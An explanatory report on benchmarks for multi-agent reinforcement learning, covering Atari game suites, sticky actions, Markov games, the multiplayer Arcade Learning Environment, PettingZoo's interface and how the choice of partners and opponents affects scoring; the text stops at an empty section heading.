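# Game benchmarks for multi-agent reinforcement learning: extending single-agent suites and designing multiplayer ones

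## What does a game benchmark test, and what changes with several players?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a second program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In a video game, the observation might be the picture on the screen, the action a push of the joystick, and the reward the points just scored. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one play-through from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the return. No one shows it the right action, so it must learn from rewards that may come long after the actions that earned them.

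Researchers usually model a single agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward *j* steps ahead by γʲ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Every finite process of this kind has at least one optimal policy, which no other policy can beat from any state. In principle, we can therefore measure how good an agent is by how far its return falls short of the optimal return.

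A suite is a set of environments that researchers publish together for comparing learning algorithms. They want to test the algorithm more than any one trained player, so they run the same algorithm on every game and look at how well it learns each one.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) set the pattern for game suites, using games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It wraps an existing emulator of the console in a layer that turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem. The layer reads the score from the running game, gives the agent the change in score as its reward, and reports when the game is over. The agent receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and has 18 actions, the nine joystick positions with and without the button. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and a game's ROM,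 the file that holds its program, typically takes up two to four kilobytes. The emulator can therefore run up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed at which people played.

The suite caught on partly because it was fast and came with a ready-made score. Bellemare and colleagues stressed three further properties. The games are varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent problems that matter, and made by outsiders. The last property guards against experimenter's bias, because researchers who build both the test and the method can easily, without meaning to, build a test that suits the method. They also proposed a practice from the rest of machine learning, in which researchers tune an algorithm on a few games (they used five) and then run it unchanged on games not used for tuning (they drew fifty at random).

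A game's score can misrepresent how well an agent plays. In the first experiments on *Tennis*, an agent that did nothing outscored every learner, because a player who refuses to serve loses no points. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a human would take to be the point of the game.

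Machado and colleagues worried more about determinism. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so in almost all games the same sequence of joystick moves from the start produces the same result every time. An agent can exploit this with an open-loop policy, which replays a fixed sequence of actions and ignores what the agent observes. To demonstrate this, they ran an algorithm they call the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried in a tree, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally makes a random change. In *Asterix* the Brute averaged 6,909 points after 50 million frames, while DQN, the neural-network agent that had made Atari famous in reinforcement learning, averaged 3,501. In *Space Invaders* the Brute scored 1,432 to DQN's 673. It did badly in other games, such as *Freeway*, but a benchmark that rewards memorising in even some games is a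 poor test of whether an agent reacts to what it sees.

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a solution. At each frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability ς and otherwise carries out the agent's new choice. They set ς to 0.25, which delays an action by a third of a frame on average, enough to disrupt a memorised sequence. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in *Asterix* and from 1,432 to 148 in *Space Invaders*. DQN's went from 3,501 to 3,123 and from 673 to 687, respectively. Researchers had already tried milder fixes, mainly starting each episode with a random number of idle moves. Idle moves vary the starting point but leave the rest of the episode deterministic, and they have no effect in *Freeway*.

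The second lesson was that agents can eventually master a fixed set of games. By 2015 DQN had reached human level on a large share of them. "Human level" here means the score of a single test player, which later researchers suspect understates what people can do. In 2020 *Agent57*, by Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, passed that mark in all 57 games of the usual set, where the best earlier agents had managed 51 and 52. Agent57 used 90 billion frames, about 47 years of continuous play, according to the score table in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). In the same table, a successor called MEME scores 364,492 points in *Asteroids* after one billion frames, while Agent57 scores 105,058 after 90 billion. By 2023 an agent could beat the human mark on the aggregate score with less than two hours of play per game. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement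 Learning Research*, reports a general sense among researchers that the suite is saturated, though he argues for keeping it.

More recent work has found weaknesses in agents that score highly. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 of the games so that researchers can change their rules, trained agents on the normal versions of 15 of them, and tested the agents on altered versions. Performance mostly dropped, in line with earlier work in which agents often failed outright when a game became *easier*, because they had learned cues specific to the original. Specialised training still has advantages. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained on a single game ranked first in 14 of 16 games against general-purpose models that take in images and text, although each run lasted only 30 seconds of play and the trained agents faced no sticky actions.

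### Adding a second player

In the one-player version of *Pong*, the agent already has an opponent, the other paddle. But the program that controls that paddle never learns, so for the agent it is part of the environment, like the way the ball bounces. Littman's 1994 paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* called this view solipsistic because it allows other agents only as part of the environment. Castro mentions a 2020 extension that lets several learning agents play the Atari games, which requires a different model.

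The standard one is the Markov game. Game theorists know it as the stochastic game, and the blog post *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* traces it to Lloyd Shapley in 1953. For *n* agents it consists of

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent *i*;
- a transition function T(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which gives the probabilities of the next state once all agents have acted;
- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) for each agent;
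- a discount factor γ.

Agent *i* tries to maximise its expected discounted return, E[Σⱼ γʲ rᵢ,ₜ₊ⱼ], where rᵢ,ₜ₊ⱼ is the reward it receives *j* steps from now. With *n* = 1, the game is a Markov decision process. With several agents and only one state, it is a matrix game, whose payoffs fit into a small table. Each agent's reward and the state transitions depend on the actions of all the agents.

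*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) sorts these games into three classes by how the agents' reward functions relate to one another. In a cooperative game, all agents have the same reward function, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-sum game, which the review calls "mixed-motive", each agent has its own reward, and the agents have some interests in common and others in conflict. A zero-sum game with two players is purely competitive, but with three, two players can do well together at the expense of the third, which makes the game behave much like a mixed-sum one.

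Littman's model assumes that every agent sees the whole state. Often each agent sees only part of it, which is called partial observability. The usual model for cooperative games of this kind is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it with a single reward function R(s, a₁, …, aₙ) for the whole team. The Dec-POMDP adds a set of possible observations for each agent, and a function that gives the probability of the team's observations, given the joint action and the resulting state. Each agent acts on its own history of observations and actions, without access to its teammates' histories.

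That last condition makes the problem much harder. Suppose two agents play a five-step game in which each has two actions and two possible observations. An agent may have seen any of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 observation histories when it acts. A deterministic policy assigns an action to each history, so each agent has 2³¹ possible policies, about two billion, and the team has 2⁶² possible pairs of policies, more than four quintillion. Amato notes that, in the worst case, the computation needed to solve a Dec-POMDP exactly grows doubly exponentially, compared with polynomially for an ordinary Markov decision process.

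### Why a score no longer belongs to one agent

Suppose two agents each choose once, at the same time, between a big target that they can only bring down together and a small target that either can bring down alone. The table gives the rewards, with Agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 goes for the big target | Agent 2 goes for the small target |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes for the big target** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
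| **Agent 1 goes for the small target** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a mixed-sum game, which game theorists call a stag hunt. The policy "always go for the big target" earns 4 with a partner who does the same and 0 with a partner who plays safe, even though the policy and the rules are the same in both cases. The partner also affects how policies rank. "Always small" earns 3 with either partner, so it loses to "always big" when tested with the first and wins when tested with the second. Averaging over a pool of partners doesn't solve this, because someone has to choose the pool, and that choice can change the ranking. "Always big" averages 2 and loses if half the partners go for the big target, but averages 3.6 and wins if nine in ten do.

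For this reason the instruction "maximise your return", which is complete for one agent, leaves the problem undefined for several. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* makes the complaint about many published papers: given one agent's policy and nothing else, there is no way to check whether the agent has reached its goal. A common repair is to define the goal for all policies at once. A best response is the policy that scores highest against given, fixed policies of the others. A set of policies (π₁, …, πₙ) is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the rest, or in symbols, if for every agent *i*

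πᵢ ∈ argmax over πᵢ′ of E[Rᵢ | πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ],

where Rᵢ here stands for agent *i*'s return and π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the other agents. No agent can then gain by changing its policy alone. In the table, both going for the big target is an equilibrium. So is both going for the small one, though everybody earns less there, since an agent that switches alone drops from 3 to 0. (There is a third, in which each agent goes for the big target with probability 3/4.) So an equilibrium is stable without necessarily being good, and a game may have several.

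The table also shows what happens while the agents are still learning. Let *p* be the probability that the partner goes for the big target. An agent that goes for the big target then earns 4*p* on average, while the small target always earns 3, so the big target is better only when *p* is above 3/4. Suppose both agents learn by shifting towards whichever action has been earning more. If both start by choosing the big target with probability 0.8, it earns 3.2 on average, so both choose it more often, which raises its average reward towards 4. If both start at 0.5, it earns 2, so both choose it less often, which lowers its average reward further, until they settle on the small target. The same algorithm in the same game therefore ends with 4 points or 3, depending on the starting probability.

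Researchers call this non-stationarity. For any one agent, the odds of the game keep changing even though the rules stay the same, because those odds depend partly on another agent that is also learning. What the agent learned about an action a thousand steps ago may no longer hold. The guarantees of single-agent theory assume that the odds are fixed. Q-learning, for instance, keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Amato notes a proof that these estimates converge for one agent in a fully observable environment, under minor assumptions, but the proof does not carry over when the other agents are learning as well.

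Many researchers accept the moving target and use self-play, in which an agent trains against, or together with, copies of itself. The agent always has a partner or opponent of about its own strength, without human players or hand-written opponents. But it learns to suit the partners and opponents it trains with. In the example, two copies that started bold end up with 4 points each and appear to play very well. If one of them plays with a copy from a run that started at 0.5, the bold one gets nothing.

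Littman's experiments show the same dependence on the other players in a competitive game. In his toy version of soccer, played on a grid of four squares by five, two players try to carry a ball into each other's goal. They choose their moves at the same moment, and a player who walks into the other loses the ball. A clever defender can block any attacker who always does the same thing in the same position, so a good policy has to randomise. Littman trained each policy for a million steps, some with ordinary Q-learning and others with minimax-Q, his variant that assumes the opponent will make the most damaging move. He then tested each policy against a player that moved at random, a simple hand-written player, and a challenger trained to beat that policy while it was held fixed. The table gives the share of games that three of the policies won.

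| Opponent in the test | Q-learning, trained against a random player | Q-learning, trained against another Q-learner | Minimax-Q, trained against another minimax-Q learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Hand-written player | 26.1% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| Challenger trained to beat the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% |

The three policies perform indistinguishably against the random player. The second does much better than the others against the hand-written player, but Littman found that it had learned, by luck, a defence that was perfect against that one opponent. It never won against the challenger. Any one of these rows would have looked like a fair measurement if published alone. The game is tiny and the experiment is more than thirty years old, so the figures are weak evidence of how large such reversals are for modern agents, but the mechanism doesn't depend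 on the size of the game.

Littman's own solution was to judge each policy by how it does against the opponent that lowers its score the most. This is a sensible standard for two players with opposed interests, since a rival can be expected to look for weaknesses. It works poorly in the other classes of game, because a partner who shares an agent's interests has no reason to play as badly for it as possible. In the game of the two targets, the worst possible partner makes "always big" worth 0 and "always small" worth 3, so the worst-case rule would send both agents to the small target, where each would score one point less than if both had chosen the big one.

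### What the designers now have to decide

In a one-player Atari game, the program determines which other characters appear and how they behave. The designers of a multiplayer suite must first decide whom an agent plays with or against during testing. They may pair it with copies of itself, agents from other training runs, a fixed cast published with the games, or an adversary trained for the purpose. These choices can produce different winners, so two laboratories that choose differently cannot compare their results even if they use the same game. The designers must also specify whether the other players keep learning during the test or stay frozen. Freezing them makes a result repeatable, but it can make the Brute's trick work again, because two frozen players that act without randomness will play the same match every time if the game has no randomness either.

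The scoring rule has to suit the class of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, it makes sense to score an agent by how it does against its worst-case opponent. In a team game, a shared return makes sense, though it doesn't show how well each member would do in another team. In a mixed-sum game, it is not obvious whether to count the agent's return, the group's return, or both. What a benchmark tests also depends on what each player can see. Two players in front of one television have the same information, so a suite with only such games doesn't test whether agents can coordinate when they have different information.

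The remaining question is whether the second player makes any difference. A game may support two players and still let each agent reach a top score while ignoring the other, and the score alone would not be enough to detect this.

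## How were Atari games opened to several players?

Many Atari 2600 games had a two-player mode, but the Arcade Learning Environment sent the emulator only one player's actions and read back only one player's score. Researchers trained two agents against each other in *Pong* as early as 2015, but they had no ready-made way to do the same across many games. Terry, Black and Santos (2020) added multiplayer support for 18 game cartridges in *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*.

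### What the emulator accepts and returns

In the single-player version, a program submits one action per call and receives one reward. Terry and colleagues changed the call to accept a list of actions, one for each player, and return a list of rewards in the same order. In two-player *Space Invaders*, a program fetches the screen, passes the same image to two policies, and sends both actions to the emulator together. They also added a call that returns the number of lives each player has left, where zero means the player is on their last life.

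A program can also ask for the game modes that support a given number of players. Cartridges often held dozens of variants of a game, each selected by a mode number. In two-player *Space Invaders* the number is 33, plus 1 for moving shields, 2 for bombs that zigzag, 4 for fast bombs, 8 for invisible aliens and 16 if the players must take turns firing. Mode 45 therefore has fast bombs and invisible aliens. Existing single-player programs still run, but an old mode number may now select a different variant because Terry and colleagues renumbered some modes to match the printed manuals.

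Some of these variants hide things from both players. In certain modes of *Combat*, a tank is invisible except when it fires or hits an obstacle. Both players see the same screen, but each also knows its own moves, so they have slightly different information about where the tanks are.

### Which games went in

Terry and colleagues extended 14 games already in the Arcade Learning Environment to several players: *Boxing*, *Double Dunk*, *Entombed*, *Flag Capture*, *Ice Hockey*, *Mario Bros*, *Othello*, *Space Invaders*, *Space War*, *Surround*, *Tennis*, *Video Checkers*, *Video Olympics* and *Wizard of Wor*. They also added four ROMs, *Combat*, *Joust*, *Maze Craze* and *Warlords*. Three of these 18 cartridges hold games different enough to count separately. *Combat* has tanks and planes, *Entombed* has a competitive and a cooperative mode, and *Video Olympics* has *Pong*, basketball, volleyball,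 *Foozpong* and *Quadrapong*. This brings the total to 24 games. Most are competitive, four are mixed-sum, and only the cooperative mode of *Entombed* is purely cooperative.

They tried to take in the existing games "as indiscriminately as possible", to avoid the experimenter's bias that Bellemare and colleagues had warned of. They left out four candidates:

- *Hangman*, because an asymmetry in the rules lets one player always win;
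- *Lost Luggage*, because its two players differ from each other in ways that would have taken too much extra work to support;
- *Freeway* and *Blackjack*, because the two players do not affect each other.

They put the number of candidates at 19, but 14 games included and four left out make 18, and they do not name another.

Leaving out *Freeway* and *Blackjack* is a sensible response to the worry that a second player may make no difference. But Terry and colleagues judged this from the rules, without running a test, and were not entirely consistent. They included *Maze Craze*, in which two players race through a maze, even though they describe most of its modes as having little interaction between the players. They chose it for its unusual planning problems, and in three of its modes players can put up fake walls to confuse each other. They chose the other new ROMs for their fame among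 human players. Three of the four new ROMs cannot be played alone, so no single-player suite could have included them.

### Repairing the rewards

In *Double Dunk*, *Othello*, *Tennis* and *Video Checkers*, a player can stall the game indefinitely by not acting, as the idle agent did in the early single-player experiments on *Tennis*. The incentive to stall grows as a learning opponent improves. A player who expects to lose would get a negative return by playing on but loses nothing more by refusing to serve, so refusing is its best response. Terry and colleagues therefore made a player who stalls for several hundred frames lose the game and receive the negative reward for a loss.

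*Entombed*, in which two players move through a scrolling maze, needed a scoring rule. The two-player version has no official score, though the manual describes a competitive and a cooperative way to play. In the competitive mode that Terry and colleagues wrote, a player who loses a life takes a penalty and the opponent gains a reward. In the cooperative mode, both players receive one point each time they pass one of a stage's five invisible sections or restart a stage. Players restart after losing a life, so they earn a point for dying. Lives are limited, so they cannot collect these points endlessly, but two players who move at random will collect some, so a low score in this mode does not show teamwork.

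These changes were probably unavoidable, since stalling would have ruined the four games it affects. But they weaken one attraction of old commercial games, which is that people outside the research made them. In *Entombed*, for example, the researchers decided what counts as doing well, although the rules of movement still come from the cartridge.

### The first baselines

Terry and colleagues then trained agents on every game to show how hard each was and to provide baselines for later research. They prepared the images in the usual way for Atari research, converting them to greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels. The network chose an action on every fourth frame and saw the last four such images together so that it could detect motion. The emulator used sticky actions with a probability of 25%, as Machado and colleagues had recommended. Terry and colleagues limited rewards to between −1 and 1 during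 training but not during testing.

A single network controlled both players and learned from the experience of both, an arrangement called parameter sharing. Two players looking at the same screen usually need to do different things, so a new step added a channel to the image to indicate which player the network was controlling.

The learning algorithm was Ape-X DQN, a version of DQN that runs many copies of the game at once and stores the steps in a shared memory. The network trains most often on the steps it predicted worst. Eight processes ran eight copies each, and the memory held 80,000 steps. In testing, the trained agent took the first player's seat against an opponent that moved at random. The researchers compared its average reward with that of a random player in the same seat. They chose a random opponent to see whether skills learned in self-play would carry over to a player the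 agent had never met.

Some agents learned recognisable tactics. In *Boxing*, the agent backed away from punches and pushed its opponent against the wall, where it could not dodge. In *Tennis*, the agent ran to the best spot for returning a simple serve and stayed there for the rest of the game. But in *Joust* and *Wizard of Wor*, the trained agent did significantly worse than random play.

Terry and colleagues think agents probably score badly in *Joust* and *Wizard of Wor* because the games are mixed-sum. In both, a player scores by killing computer-controlled enemies or the other player. Two learners that attack each other may both become cautious and kill fewer enemies, and they will keep scoring badly if they stay cautious with a harmless random partner. The researchers expect these games to need a league like the one used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* agent, which played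 against a varied population of opponents instead of only its latest copy.

This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by removing the reward for attacking the other player and training again. One reason to doubt the broad version of the explanation is that they report no such failure in *Mario Bros* and *Space Invaders*, which are also mixed-sum. In *Joust* and *Wizard of Wor*, unlike those two games, a player scores by attacking the other one directly, so the results better fit a narrower explanation, that direct attacks make self-play go wrong.

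Training may also have failed in *Joust* and *Wizard of Wor* because of flickering. According to the Farama Foundation's *Atari* page, part of the current documentation for the multiplayer games, the console often did not draw every moving object in every frame. It draws the knights in *Joust* every other frame, and some objects in *Wizard of Wor* only every third frame. An agent that sees only every fourth frame would therefore see a given knight either always or never. The standard remedy is to combine two successive frames and keep the brighter value of each pixel, but the list of preprocessing steps from 2020 does not include this. The documentation uses the same two games as its examples of flickering. That may be a coincidence, but flickering would have to be ruled out before accepting the mixed-sum explanation.

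### What a random opponent can't show

Playing a random opponent was a reasonable first check, since an agent that cannot beat one has learned little. But it does not separate good agents from mediocre ones well. In Littman's toy soccer, a policy could win more than 99% of its games against a random player and none against a challenger trained to beat it. The agent that stands still in *Tennis* may likewise succeed because its random opponent rarely places the ball where the agent isn't.

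Mixed-sum games pose a different problem, because a random player is a partner as well as an opponent and contributes little to killing the computer-controlled enemies. An agent that had learned to rely on a competent partner would do badly in this test, as would one that had learned nothing.

Terry (2023) reran the baselines with two other algorithms in the doctoral dissertation *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN, and PPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Rainbow had a memory of a million steps, more than twelve times the size of the 2020 agents' memory. The image preparation now combined pairs of successive frames to deal with flicker, and it marked the player's identity more strongly. Besides the ordinary picture, the network received a second copy with the colours inverted for one of the two players, and two flat channels encoding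 the player's number. The listed preprocessing steps no longer include sticky actions.

Terry kept the random opponent but added another test in six games that have a built-in computer opponent: *Boxing*, *Double Dunk*, *Ice Hockey*, *Pong*, *Surround* and *Tennis*. In *Pong*, the plotted averages reach about 20 points against a random player, close to the maximum of 21, but stay below zero against the built-in opponent throughout training, so both algorithms lost on average. In *Surround*, every average against the built-in opponent stays below −6. Single-player agents that trained against the built-in *Pong* opponent had been beating it for years. The agents in the dissertation had trained only against copies of themselves, and what they learned did not carry over to the built-in opponents.

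The dissertation repeats the 2020 paper's finding about *Joust* and *Wizard of Wor*, and its explanation, word for word, so it is hard to tell whether Terry observed the failure again or reused the passage. If the new runs also failed on these games, flicker cannot be the whole cause, since the new preparation corrects for most of it.

### One interface for very different games

Opening the emulator made Atari games playable by several agents, but researchers who also wanted to run their algorithms on chess, poker or a team of simulated robots faced a different interface for nearly every environment. In *PettingZoo*, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) describe a library that puts 63 environments, including the multiplayer Atari games, behind a single interface. They modelled it on Gym, OpenAI's library, which had done the same for single-agent learning. In Gym, a program repeatedly sends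 one action and gets back an observation, a reward and a signal indicating whether the episode is over.

The obvious way to extend the interface to several players is to send all the actions at once and get back all the observations and rewards at once. This matches the partially observable stochastic game, a generalisation of the Markov game in which each agent has its own partial observations and reward. It also suits the Atari emulator, which takes a list and returns a list. Terry and colleagues point out that it suits other games badly. In chess, one player has nothing to do while the other moves, so the program must send dummy actions. When a player dies or a new one appears, the lists change length in the middle of an episode, and learning code written for a fixed number of players must handle the change.

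Another model for games with turns is the extensive-form game from game theory, which represents every possible sequence of moves as a path through a tree. DeepMind's OpenSpiel library uses it for board and card games. Terry and colleagues find it too complicated for a general interface. Its formal definition also gives rewards only at the end of the game, whereas most reinforcement learning needs them during play.

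Their more serious objection to modeling moves as simultaneous is that most game programs handle them one player at a time. Suppose Alice and Bob both want to step onto the only free square of a grid, and the program handles Alice's move first. The table shows what happens in PettingZoo's two modes.

| Step | Parallel mode | Turn-by-turn mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice and Bob both see that the square is free. | Alice sees that the square is free. |
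| 2 | Both choose to move there. | Alice moves there, and the program updates the grid. |
| 3 | The program moves Alice, then finds the square taken and leaves Bob where he was. | Bob sees Alice on the square and chooses another move. |
| 4 | Both receive a new observation and a reward. | Alice's next turn begins. She receives her reward, including anything that Bob's move caused. |

In the parallel mode, Bob acted on an observation that was out of date by the time the program processed his move. Because Alice always comes first in the list, Bob loses every such conflict, and a learning algorithm will adapt to this error, called a race condition, as if it were a rule of the game.

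Terry and colleagues found an error that had gone unnoticed for years in a popular open-source version of *Cleanup*, a game in which agents must clean a river so that apples will grow. Each agent can fire a cleaning beam that travels up to five tiles and stops at the first dirty tile it hits. When two agents moved to the same tile, the program chose between them at random, but it always fired the beams in the same order. In one arrangement of two agents and two dirty tiles, the agent listed first cleans the near tile, and the other agent's beam then passes over it and cleans the far one. If the agents swap labels, the agent that had cleaned the far tile now fires first, its beam stops at the near tile, and the far tile stays dirty. The same positions and actions therefore gave different results depending on which agent had which label.

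Terry and colleagues also found a subtler problem in *Pursuit*, where eight pursuers chase 30 evaders on a grid and each pursuer earns five points for helping to surround one. The program checked for captures only after the pursuers had moved and the evaders had then moved at random, so a pursuer could help surround an evader and earn nothing because the evader then moved away. They say that letting the evaders move second is not in itself a mistake, but it adds noise to the reward, and a single summed reward per step hides the source of that noise. They removed it by swapping two lines of code. With the change, Ape-X DQN earned 22% more reward on average over four training runs, and PPO earned 16% more. Part of this gain may come from captures being easier to score rather than from better learning.

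### Turn by turn, or all at once

PettingZoo's main mode treats every game as a cycle, which Terry and colleagues call the agent environment cycle. The library names the agent whose turn it is, gives it its latest observation and the reward it has accumulated since it last acted, receives its action, and moves on to the next agent. Rewards accumulate between turns because a move may affect the agent's reward only after the other agents have responded, as when a chess player learns from the opponent's reply that a move was a blunder.

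The cycle can handle a changing set of players because the environment selects which player acts next. When a player dies in the four-player game *Warlords*, for example, it gets one last turn to receive its final reward, submits an empty action and leaves the rotation. The order can also change mid-game, as when someone plays a reverse card in *Uno*.

Terry and colleagues prove that every game in the turn-by-turn form has an equivalent in the simultaneous form, and vice versa. Both forms can therefore describe the same games, and the argument for turns is about which mistakes programmers are likely to make. It is a good argument for grid worlds like *Cleanup*, but the turn-by-turn form can also lead to mistakes. If Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors and Alice chooses first, the environment has to hide her choice until Bob has made his. If the programmer forgets this, Bob can always win.

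The Atari games need this kind of waiting too, because the emulator cannot advance without both players' actions. In the turn-by-turn mode, the first player's action therefore waits for the second player's, and both act on the same moment of the game, as in the parallel mode. Any race condition in the original game remains, because the game's program, not the interface, decides who gets a contested point. The emulator reports each player's reward for the whole step, so the turn-by-turn mode cannot show whose action caused it. For these games, the turn-by-turn mode is useful mainly because the same learning code also works for chess and because it handles players who drop out.

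PettingZoo also has a parallel mode, which takes all agents' actions together. Terry and colleagues added it because calling the program separately for each agent is slow when there are many, and they expect serious problems above about 10,000 agents. The Farama Foundation still describes this mode as secondary, for games in which agents can be assumed to act at the same time. A lot of learning code also works best with a fixed set of agents. Terry's dissertation describes a companion library, SuperSuit, with an option called "black death" that keeps dead players formally in the game, sends them blank images and ignores their actions.

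### Later experiments on the games

Two later studies trained agents on some of these games through PettingZoo. Both date from before 2025 and used fairly small networks, so they are better evidence about the games than about what agents can do now. The networks received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the picture, so they did not have to learn to interpret images. Both studies cut off every episode after 200 steps of four frames each, or about 13 seconds of play, so their results concern only the opening of each game.

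In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) found that single-agent algorithms did well in two-player *Pong* when each agent treated the other as part of the environment, despite the lack of any theoretical guarantee. For each of five training runs, every pair of algorithms played three episodes, swapped sides and played again. DRON, a variant of DQN that also models its opponent, did best, with plain DQN close behind. No other algorithm won more than half its games, including two designed for several agents. The researchers suggest that a *Pong* player can do well by watching only the ball, in which case a model of the opponent adds little.

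Their reason for swapping sides also applies to the 2020 baselines. In two-player *Pong*, the first player always serves first and whoever wins a point serves the next, so the first seat has an advantage. Terry and colleagues always put the trained agent in that seat. They compared it with a random player in the same seat, which removes the bias, but their scores do not show how well the agent plays from the other side.

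Lee and colleagues also tested one network playing both paddles in *Pong* without an input identifying which paddle it was controlling. Every algorithm struggled to learn the game except one with a memory of earlier observations, which could work out from them which paddle responded to its actions. Identifying the player made no difference in *Space Invaders*, which they had changed into a cooperative game with a shared score. Both players have the same job in that game, so the network can treat them alike.

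Saadat and Zhao (2024), in *Enhancing Two-Player Performance Through Single-Player Knowledge Transfer*, solved the same problem in another way. They identified the bytes of memory that held each player's position, score and lives, and swapped them whenever the second player was to move, so that the network's own data always appeared in the first player's bytes. To test whether agents learn the two-player version of a game better after learning the one-player version, they trained agents on the one-player version for 10 million steps, copied the network, froze its first two layers, and continued with self-play for 20,000 episodes. They compared these agents with others that started the two-player game from scratch, over five runs in each of ten environments.

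The agents with a head start of 10 million practice steps did clearly better than those without in *Double Dunk*, *Space Invaders* and *Tennis*, and about equally well in several other games. They averaged 4.0 points to 1.5 in the last *Space Invaders* episode, but 5.0 to 5.2 in *Pong*. Their two-player training took 27% less time on average, not counting the earlier practice.

Each agent was scored in matches against an earlier copy of itself, and the two kinds of agent never played each other. This weakens the comparison, especially in the competitive games. In *Tennis*, one agent averaged 2.4 against its own copy and the other averaged −0.8 against its own, but these scores don't establish which would win a match between them, since a strong player facing a strong copy may score close to zero. Lee and colleagues' head-to-head matches avoid this problem.

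### The state of the software in 2026

The Farama Foundation maintains both the emulator and PettingZoo. According to the foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), PettingZoo 1.26.0 came out on 26 April 2026, and a small correction followed the next day. The release added support for the two newest versions of Python and removed some non-Atari environments. Development is slow but has not stopped. The previous two releases came out in April 2025 and January 2024.

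The multiplayer emulator is still a separate package. The Farama Foundation's *Multi-Agent Arcade Learning Environment Python Interface* describes it as a fork of the Arcade Learning Environment, meaning a copy developed separately, and it also supports current versions of Python. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), which cover the main, single-player emulator, list a version of 29 May 2026 that can run batches of games on graphics processors, but no release that adds multiplayer support. Improvements to the single-player emulator therefore reach the multiplayer games only if someone ports them.

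Sticky actions and the fix for flicker are also still optional. The documentation of the multiplayer games recommends both and shows how to add them, but the games are deterministic and flicker unless the user does so. Two laboratories can therefore report scores under the same game name after testing their agents under different conditions.

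## Which kinds of game should a suite include?

Bellemare and colleagues wanted their single-player games to be varied enough to support a claim that an algorithm is general. A multiplayer suite also needs variety in how the players' interests and information relate, which a long list of duels with different graphics would not provide. By this standard, the multiplayer Atari suite is unbalanced.

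### What the labels in the Atari suite hide

Terry and colleagues label 13 of their 18 ROMs competitive and four mixed-sum. The other, *Entombed*, has a competitive mode and a cooperative mode. Counting games rather than ROMs gives 19 competitive, four mixed-sum and one cooperative. They included nearly every suitable game, so these proportions mostly reflect what companies chose to sell to Atari owners. By contrast, 37 of the 50 environments in Melting Pot, a suite that DeepMind built for research, are not zero-sum, according to *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025).

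The labels are also coarse. *Warlords* counts as competitive because only the last survivor of its four players wins, but until two are left, players can gain by attacking the strongest one together. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies such alliances in much smaller games. In one, Matching, three players each choose A or B and divide a prize of 1. If all three make the same choice, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, the two who match get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing.

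Suppose one player always chooses A. The other two could shut that player out by both choosing B, and earn 1/2 each. But a player who chooses B alone gets nothing, whereas A earns 1/3 if the partner also chooses A and 1/2 if the partner chooses B. A is therefore never the worse choice for either of them, and Hughes and colleagues found that two learning agents settled on it from almost any starting point, earning 1/3 each. They then generated 1,000 random three-player games of this size. In 54% of them, a stubborn player could create a similar situation, in which the other two would gain from an alliance but each had a reason not to join it. This figure can't be applied to *Warlords*, which lasts much longer and has more players and actions.

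The four-player modes of *Video Olympics* combine competition and cooperation in another way. In two-against-two *Pong*, teammates have identical rewards and the teams have opposite ones. The game counts as competitive, but each player also has to coordinate with a partner. As Hughes and colleagues point out, fixed teams remove the problem of choosing allies, so two-against-two *Pong* cannot replace *Warlords*.

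"Mixed-sum" is the loosest label, since it covers everything that is neither competitive nor cooperative. The mixed-sum games that most interest researchers are often social dilemmas, in which each player is tempted to act selfishly although all would do better if everyone cooperated. *Space Invaders* isn't obviously a social dilemma. A player scores by shooting aliens, which also protects the other player, so selfish play mostly helps both. A player also scores when an alien destroys the other ship, but the game ends once the two have lost three lives between them, so the loss hurts both. The temptation is stronger in *Joust* and *Wizard of Wor*, where players can score by killing each other. The suite does not include *Outlaw*, a shooting game that Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues suggested as an approximation of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, in *Multiagent Cooperation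 and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

### What a suite should vary

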